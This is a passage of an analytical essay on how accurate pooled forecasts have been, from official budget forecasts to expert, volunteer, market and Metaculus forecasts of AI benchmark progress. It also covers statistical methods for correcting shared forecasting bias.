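Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) found that official forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average. They overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They overestimated the budget balance by 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.5% of national income over the same horizons. The bias was larger during booms, when governments assumed the boom would last, and in euro-area countries, where rules limited deficits and an optimistic forecast let a government claim it would meet them.

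White House growth forecasts fit the pattern. Its five-year forecasts have been too high by 0.5 points a year, compared with 0.1 for Blue Chip's. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* shows that in 2025 the White House's growth forecast was again well above those of CBO and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. White House economists had also projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028. CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, puts actual growth at about 2.5% in fiscal 2025 and 2.2% in fiscal 2026 in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. It cautions that unrelated events can also make such projections miss. CBO must also assume that current laws continue, so the forecasts don't all rest on the same assumptions.

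Frankel's main counterexample is Chile, whose official forecasts weren't too optimistic, even in booms. Its budget rule depends on the long-run price of copper and the economy's normal level of output, and the government gets estimates of both from panels of independent experts. For copper, each expert forecasts the average price over the next ten years, and the finance ministry discards the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. This process is closer to LEAP than the German and American arrangements are, because the result is calculated by formula and no minister can persuade the members to agree on a higher price.

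But governments choose their forecasting procedures, so all these comparisons are hard to interpret. A finance minister who sets up an independent panel may already want honest forecasts, and would then have produced fairly honest ones without it. Chile may have had both good panels and unusually careful politicians. Buettner and Kauder studied only twelve countries, so they could not control for many such differences.

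Comparing a state's forecast errors before and after a reform can overstate the reform's effect, because states often change their procedures after an embarrassing miss, and the next few errors would probably be smaller anyway. A fairer study would leave out the miss that prompted the reform and compare the state's errors with those made in the same years by states that have similar taxes but adopted the same procedure later. Other reforms made at the same time could still affect the result, but this would be much stronger evidence than a comparison of states that use consensus forecasting with those that don't.

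### A duty to explain differences

A 2011 European Union directive on national budgets has a requirement much like asking panel members to explain departures from a baseline. Governments must compare their forecasts with the European Commission's latest ones and explain any significant differences. They must also review their past forecasts. If a review finds a significant bias lasting at least four consecutive years, the government must act on it and say publicly what it is doing.

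It's hard to tell whether the duty has made forecasts more accurate. Many countries were setting up independent fiscal councils in the same period, and since 2013 euro-area governments have had to use economic forecasts that an independent body produced or endorsed. Any of these changes could have made forecasts less optimistic. Smaller differences from the Commission's forecasts wouldn't prove that the duty works either, because they could result from herding.

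A better test would count, among only the differences that governments explained, how often the outcome was closer to the government's forecast than to the Commission's. If it usually was, the governments' reasons contained useful information, but if their forecasts were usually further off and too optimistic, the duty to explain mainly produced excuses.

The four-year threshold also involves a trade-off. Even if forecasts are unbiased and their errors independent, all four will miss in the same direction in one out of eight four-year periods. Waiting longer would reduce these false alarms, but a real bias may be gone by then. Croushore (2010), in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*, found several periods of persistent error in two American surveys, but each had nearly ended by the time anyone could identify it. Correcting for the error at that point could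 make the next forecasts worse. However, interest rates were overestimated for decades, which shows the danger of leaving a lasting bias uncorrected.

### What carries over to AI trends

The arguments for averaging and anonymity should apply fairly well to AI panels, because neither depends on what the panel is forecasting. But an organiser can't assume that an AI panel will have error rates similar to the economists'. Economic growth tends to return to a normal range, so its long-run average is a useful guide. AI time horizons have been doubling and have no normal level to return to, while benchmark scores approach a ceiling. A forecast of no change is therefore a very weak baseline for AI, and beating it would be almost no evidence of skill.

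Economists have also had more chances to learn from their mistakes. CBO's comparisons include six American recessions and three changes in productivity growth, which is still a small sample. METR's time-horizon series goes back only to 2019 and contains one apparent change of pace, which is too few to estimate how quickly an AI panel notices such changes. Output growth means much the same thing in 2025 as it did in 1985, but an AI panel may have to switch benchmarks before its record on the old one is long enough to be useful.

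Of these findings, an AI panel should take the delay in recognising new trends most seriously, and it can prepare by asking members how likely the pace is to change. Suppose METR's record stands at 3.1 hours. In a year it would reach about 10 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 25 hours if it doubled every four. If members consider only these two paths, their median forecast stays at 10 hours even as the chance they give the faster pace rises from 10% to 49%. Their 75th-percentile forecast jumps to 25 hours once that chance passes 25%, but a direct question about the pace would show every increase.

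## How accurate pooled forecasts of AI capability have been

Results are now available for pooled AI forecasts from four groups: participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, LEAP's panel, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, and 421 volunteers who made forecasts for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI. The first three groups mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The volunteers came much closer on benchmarks, although some of their accuracy was luck.

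### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's forecasters finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They forecast scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as published in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

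| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities the groups gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, an unbiased group's figures should average about 50% over many questions, and both groups were far below that.

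The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so the results were not independent. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore overstates the evidence of bias. If fast progress would have produced all four together, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. An 8.6% event happens about once in twelve tries, so the experts' miss is much weaker evidence of bias than a 1-in-500 event would be.

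Over all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even though the superforecasters had given the AI outcomes less than half the probability that the experts had. A group can therefore have a good overall record and still forecast AI poorly. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with members' forecasts of long-term risks, so it can't be used to decide whose long-range views to trust. The median of the members' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual members' forecasts, but taking the median couldn't remove an error that most members shared.

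The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The forecasters weren't simply sceptical of new technology, and an organiser who had corrected all their technology forecasts for the error on AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

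### LEAP's early results

Most of LEAP's questions resolve in 2027 or later, but AI has already passed some of the forecasts. In November and December 2025, members forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

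Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, but the two figures are compatible. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Solving eight would give 53%, so the accounts differ by three problems, which another model or a later attempt could have solved before the year ended. Todd doesn't identify the model or the problem set, so 33% is the firmer figure. Either score is more than twice the forecast for 2026 and at least equal to the one for 2030.

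With so few problems, however, luck can strongly affect the results. The best models had each solved one problem when members answered, so the median expert was in effect forecasting about two by the end of 2026 and five by 2030. A system that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The platform also changes its problems, and with four separate sets, that system would have a 51% chance of solving at least five in one or more sets. A member who forecast the best system's typical result, rather than its luckiest, would have forecast too low.

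According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave a 50% chance that the top score on FrontierMath would be at least 55% by 2027, and the same chance that it would be at least 75% by 2030. The public's median forecast for 2030 was a score of 50%. The record was about 41% at the end of 2025 and, according to Todd, 94% by September 2026.

That last score almost certainly comes from the corrected problems Epoch released in June, because a model could hardly reach 94% on the original set with so many wrong answers in the answer key. LEAP's rules use the original set, so the official result may be lower. The corrections may also account for some of the rise. If 30% of the original answers were wrong, a model that scored 41% could have solved 58% of the problems whose listed answers were right. But even a rise from 58% to 94% in nine months would be much faster than the median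 expert expected.

Members also forecast what share of people's work would involve generative AI. Todd reports that most expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. The outdated baseline described earlier may explain what looks like another underestimate. Members saw a baseline of 2%, so they were forecasting that use would double, but it grew by only 39% from the revised baseline of 4.1%. They may therefore have overestimated growth. Doubling the revised baseline would have given a forecast of 8.2%, which is too high. The revised baseline is itself uncertain.

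The result for revenue was clearer. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) The companies had already reached $100 billion by July. The median time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026, discussed earlier, had also nearly been reached by May.

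When forecasts are scored before their deadlines, underestimates show up first, because a record can pass a forecast early but nobody can call a forecast too high until the deadline. Even an unbiased panel scored in September would seem to have mostly underestimated progress, so a count of LEAP's misses on 2026 questions by direction would be misleading before the year ends. This doesn't explain the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath, where AI reached the levels forecast for 2030 at least four years early.

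### Researchers' dates

AI Impacts asked researchers mostly for dates. According to Todd, their median answer for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after they answered, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Validating the Millennium solution could take several years, and LEAP's question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's decision. Members who gave a low chance of a solution by the end of 2027 may therefore score well even if the proof is correct.

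A median date of 2054 leaves some chance of an earlier solution. If a researcher thought the event was about equally likely in every year until it happened, and had a 50% chance of happening by 2054, they would have given it about a 5% chance of happening within the first two years. The result is surprising under that forecast, but it is only one result.

The survey's best-known forecast, the date by which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, can't be scored yet, but it has moved earlier in each new round. It was 2061 in the first round and 2042 in the latest, and Portfolio gives medians of 2059 for 2022 and 2047 for 2023. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Repeated revisions in one direction can indicate slow updating, as explained earlier, but three are weak evidence, especially since different people answered each round. *Thousands of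 AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round, compared with 738 in 2022.

The wording of the question affects the forecast even more than the year of the survey does. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 median for every task. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. If such machines arrive in 2050, the task forecast will have been eight years too early, while the occupation forecast may prove decades too late.

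The survey samples may also be skewed in two opposing ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journal the survey used to choose whom to invite. The mathematics forecast fits the second concern better, but one question isn't enough to show which effect is larger.

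### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited its volunteers on X and through its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The pooled forecast was the median of the volunteers' median forecasts, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

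The volunteers forecast scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven machine learning problems, scored so that a human expert gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath tests mathematics. Volunteers could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Baseline | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
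|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average, 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But only about a third of the volunteers gave ranges, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the hundreds of ranges provide at most seven independent tests.

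The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined forecast was 40%.

The 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch, whose tests determined the result at the end of the year, measured o3 at 18.7%. A volunteer who started from OpenAI's figure and correctly predicted the later gain would have forecast about 46%.

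The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case 1.1 was too low. OSWorld's result was 66.3% when Epoch AI first published its analysis and 72.6% after a correction, so the forecast error grew from about 6 points to about 13. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of the tasks in July.

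The volunteers' reasons help explain the largest benchmark error, which was on Cybench. Some pointed to the difficulty of the tasks without extrapolating the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, volunteers overestimated progress. Their median forecast was 88%, slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model tested by Epoch had solved.

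They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result.

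The volunteers' revenue forecast of $16 billion was only about half the result, partly because the baseline they saw used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Their forecast was 3.4 times that baseline. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure gives about $22 billion, which would have removed about half the miss when measured in doublings. Unexpectedly fast growth explains the other half. If the volunteers would have adjusted their growth rate after seeing the newer figure, the baseline explains less of the miss.

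AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its results will not be known until the year ends.

### Why the volunteers did better

One possible reason the volunteers came closer on benchmarks than the other groups is that they followed AI closely and mostly expected rapid progress, so they may have been less likely to dismiss it. But outlook made little difference among the volunteers. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task only after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

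But that comparison includes few real sceptics. Only a tenth of the volunteers expected such machines to arrive after 2040, while LEAP's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, even under a less demanding definition. The survey therefore can't show how well people with LEAP members' views would have done.

The volunteers also forecast only about a year ahead. If forecasters expect progress at half the true rate, doubling the forecast horizon doubles their error on the logit scale. This probably made forecasts in the 2022 tournament less accurate, because forecasters had to predict up to three years ahead. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy. LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 was also about a year ahead, and a new model exceeded it within weeks.

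Updated baselines may have helped too. Of the 413 volunteers whom AI Digest ranked, 275 answered after o3 appeared. The FrontierMath forecasts show how much the news of o3 mattered, but the volunteers chose when to answer. Those who answered later may have differed from those who answered earlier, and some may have read more about o3 than the survey included.

The surveys used different benchmarks and started at different times, and the volunteers' results were scored only at the deadline, which avoided the problem with LEAP's early misses. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, it isn't possible to tell from the data which difference improved the forecasts. LEAP and AI Digest each used one basic design. No published study appears to have varied the timetable, the membership or the rules about explaining forecasts within an AI panel and compared the accuracy.

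An organiser could separate the main explanations by asking LEAP members and AI Digest's volunteers the same questions in the same week, with everyone forecasting one year and three years ahead. Everyone could revise their forecasts, but only a random half of each group would be shown new records as they appeared. Comparing the results would test whether accuracy depends on who is forecasting, how far ahead they forecast, and whether they see new records.

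Even this experiment could mislead if it ran for only one year. If showing members every new record simply raises their forecasts, it would look like an improvement in a year of fast progress and a mistake in a slow one. The organiser would have to repeat the experiment until it had covered both kinds of year.

### How strong is the evidence of bias?

Pooled forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. The tournament's forecasters underestimated all four AI results in the table, LEAP's experts badly underestimated two benchmarks, and AI Impacts' researchers seem to have expected major mathematical results decades later than they came. The AI Digest survey is an exception, with forecasts that were far too low on Cybench and somewhat too low on OSWorld, but slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly right on the other two.

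The evidence on AI's effects in the world is more mixed. Forecasters underestimated revenue, but the volunteers expected public concern about technology to be about three times as high as it was. LEAP's members underestimated AI use at work, perhaps because of the baseline. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Errors on benchmark questions are therefore a poor basis for correcting forecasts of adoption or public opinion.

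All these capability results depend on the same underlying pace of progress, so the errors are correlated. The earlier formula for correlated forecasters also works for questions. If the errors on m questions have a correlation of r, their average is as informative as

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. With r = 0.5, twenty questions count as only 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand count as 2.0. Adding years of results helps much more than adding benchmarks.

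The groups' results also cover much of the same period of fast progress. The AI Digest survey covers 2025, the tournament's AI results run to mid-2025, and LEAP's cover 2025 and 2026. Todd explains that, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two. These forecasts were sensible, but they were too low because progress stayed on the faster trend. They would have been too high if the older rate had returned.

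Todd also admits that he underestimated how much progress a small rise near the bottom of a benchmark's scale represents. A panel whose members make the same mistake will keep underestimating scores on new benchmarks, even if the pace of progress never changes.

I think typical expert panels have probably had a real bias towards predicting slow capability progress. The misses are large, and the dates forecast in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier over eight years, a much longer period than the recent one of rapid progress. But we can't tell from these results how large the bias will be next year, especially since panel members have now seen many of these misses.

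### Correcting a shared bias without overshooting

To measure a shared bias, an organiser must first put the errors on comparable scales. For benchmark scores, each error can be the logit of the result minus the logit of the forecast. For time horizons and revenue, it can be the number of doublings by which the result exceeds the forecast. A positive error then means the forecast was too low. The organiser should analyse capability and adoption separately, compare only forecasts made the same length of time ahead, and wait for each question's deadline.

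The AI Digest survey allows a small test for bias, using its four benchmarks that are scored in percentages. The forecast errors on the logit scale are −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.03 for Cybench, 0.57 for OSWorld and 0.03 for FrontierMath. The average error is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.34 even if the four are independent, so there is no clear evidence of bias.

Suppose the organiser nonetheless corrects each forecast by the average error on the other three benchmarks:

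| Benchmark | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 64% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 49% | 40.7% |

The correction improves the forecast for OSWorld, barely changes the one for Cybench, and makes the other two worse. The average miss rises from 10 to 12 points. A real organiser would have a harder task, because they would have to base the correction on earlier years, when the pace of progress was different.

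A better method is to apply only part of the observed error. Suppose that the error on each question is the sum of a lasting bias b, a surprise shared by all that year's questions, and an error specific to the question. Let their variances be B, v and w, where B describes how much the organiser expected panels' biases to vary before seeing any results. After T years with m questions each, the best correction for normally distributed errors is the average error multiplied by

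k = B/(B + (v + w/m)/T).

For example, suppose B and v are 0.25, w is 0.5, and there are ten questions a year. If the average error in the first year is 0.8, k is 0.45 and the correction is 0.36. This raises a 60% forecast to 68%, whereas correcting for the full error would raise it to 77%. If the average is still 0.8 after four years, k is 0.77 and the corrected forecast is about 73%. Because the organiser has to guess B, v and w at first, it should publish those guesses and the original forecast alongside the corrected one.

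Doubling the number of questions in the first year would barely change k, because the surprise shared by that year's questions would remain. Shared surprises are also a reason to widen the panel's range. If the pace of progress varies unpredictably from year to year, raising the median will fix some misses and cause others, but a wider range allows for both fast and slow years.

Correcting a panel's forecasts is especially risky when the organiser applies the error from one large miss to other forecasts. LEAP's median FrontierMath forecast implied a rise of about 0.45 a year on the logit scale from April 2025 to the end of 2030. Through September 2026, the record rose by about 3.0 a year, nearly seven times as fast, if the repaired test is treated as equivalent to the original. Multiplying the number of doublings in LEAP's 2026 time-horizon forecast by the same factor would raise that forecast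 from 3.4 hours to more than 300 hours.

Members may also correct themselves. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed the halfway forecasts and his misunderstanding of benchmark scores, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. An organiser who estimated a bias from his early forecasts and adjusted his later ones for it would correct the same error twice. To reduce this risk, the organiser can give recent errors more weight and ask members whether they have already adjusted for past misses. The organiser should keep any new correction hidden until members have submitted their forecasts.

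Forecasters can also underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a 2026 forecast by someone who had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025. Early in 2026, the best AI system had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster chose 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, but about a month later considered that too low. If an organiser had lowered this person's forecasts to correct for 2025, the new one would have been even worse.

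## Comparing a panel with markets, trend lines and AI forecasters

The forecaster who chose 24 hours worked alone, starting from a published trend. This approach costs almost nothing, whereas LEAP's experts cost up to $678,000 a year. An organiser could also check prediction market prices, follow a small group that builds explicit models, or ask an AI system. Hardly anyone has compared a panel with one of these alternatives on the same AI questions after they resolved, so the best comparisons come from geopolitics, where questions resolve sooner.

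### Markets against polls

A market pools information through trading. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to gain by paying 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens, and buying the contract pushes its price up. Confident traders can bet more, so they influence the price more, and the organiser doesn't have to identify them.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports the main experiment comparing markets with polls. Over two seasons of the IARPA tournament, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records,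 and then corrected the result for poor calibration. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

An AI panel can't easily copy those adjustments. Its members all answer within a few weeks, so discounting old forecasts helps little within a wave. Too few of its questions have resolved to weight members by accuracy, and extremizing is risky when members share so much evidence. For its first few years, the panel's pooled forecast will resemble the plain average, which was less accurate than the market.

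The choice of forecasters may matter more than the choice between a market and a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of ordinary ones, while markets and team polls were statistically tied.

Even an accurate market may be only slightly better than a simple formula. Daniel Reeves and his coauthors found in 2010 that markets beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box-office takings. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that these percentages understate the markets' value. For sports, adding the teams' records to a model that used only home advantage improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved on that by another 0.4, half as much as the records had added. An AI panel's lead over a trend line will be easier to judge if the organiser also reports the trend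 line's lead over a forecast of no change.

Market prices and pooled forecasts are well calibrated on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

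*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) looked for such errors on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, using calibration slopes. Multiplying a price's log odds by the slope gives roughly the log odds that match actual outcomes. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was about 0.53 higher for large trades than for the smallest. If a 70% price set by a small trade meant a 70% chance, the same price set by a large trade would mean about 79%. This difference didn't appear reliably on Polymarket, so a correction that works on one exchange may not work on another.

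Markets have a more serious problem with distant dates. Suppose an AI contract pays a dollar in ten years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰, or about 68 cents, today. A buyer who puts the chance of "yes" at p will pay at most 0.68p, and someone betting on "no" who puts it at q will pay at most 0.68(1 − q). Together they have to put up the full dollar, which they will do only if

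p − q ≥ 1.04¹⁰ − 1 = 0.48.

When a question won't resolve for many years, two people whose probabilities are 40 points apart won't trade, because trading would tie up their money, so neither forecast affects the market price. With one year to go, a gap of four points is enough for them to trade. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds, but a panel member can answer a question about 2040 without tying up any money.

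### Metaculus and Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters on Metaculus stake their reputations rather than money, so the site can keep questions open for decades. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, produced the best-known comparison of its AI forecasts with those of other groups.

In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting company that offers prizes for accuracy. Its forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. The best score was already 50.3% by June 2022. But image recognition systems became resistant to deliberately misleading pictures more slowly than the forecasters expected.

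Steinhardt later compared several groups' forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. Metaculus's forecasts and his own were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated the scores the most. The experts and superforecasters from the 2022 tournament fell in between.

This result is encouraging for Metaculus, but it covers only two benchmarks in a single year of fast progress, and Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts. It also doesn't show whether Metaculus did well because of the platform or because of its users. People who choose to forecast AI there probably follow the field closely, like AI Digest's volunteers, and might have done as well in an ordinary survey.

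A longer record could also mislead if it includes events whose outcomes became known early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. When the researchers collected the data, 35 of the events already had known outcomes, although their scheduled resolution dates were still in the future. Including those 35, only 1.7% of the events, visibly changed the calibration curve.

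This is the distortion described earlier for LEAP's 2026 questions, and it can be extreme. Suppose a platform asks whether AI will pass each of 100 milestones within ten years. Forecasters give each milestone a 50% chance, and exactly half will be passed, at five a year. After two years, ten questions have resolved yes, and none can resolve no until the deadline. If only the resolved questions are scored, events given a 50% chance will appear to happen every time, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. As with LEAP's questions, the solution is to wait until each question's original deadline has passed before scoring it.

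Nobody can yet score Metaculus's forecasts of when general AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus's expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a more demanding definition that includes robotics.

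Most of that change must be revision, because far fewer than 45 years have passed. Forecasters who had fully used the evidence at the start would rarely have needed to revise so far. But a large revision can still be right. Because anyone can change the crowd's date at any time, readers have no fixed forecast by which to judge the crowd. An organiser who wants to compare Metaculus with a panel should save the pooled Metaculus forecast on the day each panel wave closes.

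### Which trend to continue

A trend line uses only past measurements, so its forecast depends on which ones it includes. For AI, the hardest choice has been whether to include the years before 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

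The index allows a simple test. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, its o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The table uses those scores to forecast the record for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167:

| Starting point | Rate of progress | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-4 to o1, 9.4 points a year | 159 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Epoch's estimate before April 2024, about 8 points a year | 159 |
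| GPT-5, August 2025 | o1 to GPT-5, 11.6 points a year | 163 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Epoch's estimate after April 2024, 15 points a year | 166 |

The faster trend gives almost exactly the right answer, but Epoch estimated it from data that ran to December 2025. Someone drawing the line in August 2025 would have had fewer months of fast progress to work from. The forecasts that use only earlier scores are 4 to 8 points too low. Simple extrapolation is therefore also slow to reflect a change of pace, though less so if the forecaster drops old data.

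The forecaster doesn't have to choose one trend and ignore the other. Suppose the two rates, 8 and 15 points a year, seem equally likely at the start, and records scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points. After t years the lines are d = 7t points apart. If a new record falls exactly on the fast line, it multiplies the odds in favour of that line by

exp(d²/2σ²).

After six months, d is 3.5 and the odds are about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 82%. After a year, the odds are over 400 to 1, but they would be only about 4.6 to 1 with twice the scatter. An organiser can publish both lines with the current probability of each, which is more useful than a single line halfway between them.

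Trend lines also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, though by less than the experts did. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to about 41% at the end of the year. Repeating that rise on the logit scale gives 67% for September 2026. If 30% of the original answers were wrong, applying the same method to only the problems with correct answers gives 84%. The actual record was 94%, probably on the repaired test. LEAP's median expert expected only 55% by 2027. The comparison favors the trend lines, because they use the record from the end of 2025, which the experts had not seen.

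The closest to a fair comparison is LEAP's time-horizon question for the end of 2026. The experts' median matched the older, slower seven-month trend, and the record had nearly reached that median by May, so the faster trend looks likely to be more accurate. If it is, a simple extrapolation of that trend will have beaten a panel of several hundred paid experts. But extrapolating the seven-month trend would have given about the same forecast as the panel.

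### Small groups with explicit models

A small group can add to a trend line by modelling why the trend might change. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI could automate its own research and then improve faster. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, and reports the group's estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At those rates, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take between 22 and 29 months.

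The authors made that estimate themselves, and it depends on which predictions they count. Progress was behind the scenario overall, but revenue was well ahead of it. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

A slower pace than the scenario's wasn't entirely a mistake either, because the scenario was meant to show the most likely path (the mode), not one with an even chance of being too fast or too slow (the median). Progress could come only a few years earlier than the mode but decades later, so the median falls after the mode. Comparisons between the scenario and LEAP's median need to account for this difference.

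By November 2026, the comparison had changed again. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. This had surprised their own model, so they compared it with simpler methods. The table gives some of their dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue recent progress in AI systems' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
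| Continue the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The results are more than a year apart, but a reader can see why. The full model gives the earliest result partly because it includes automation speeding up further automation, which the extrapolations leave out. Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may exaggerate how much AI helps. A reader who distrusts the self-reports can ignore that row and keep the others, but can't remove one assumption from a panel's median to see how the forecast changes.

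The agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods rely on data about a single company. The forecasters also work together and discuss their results, so their errors are probably highly correlated. A small group is a good source of arguments for a panel to examine, but it can't show how much informed people disagree.

### Todd's comparison of groups

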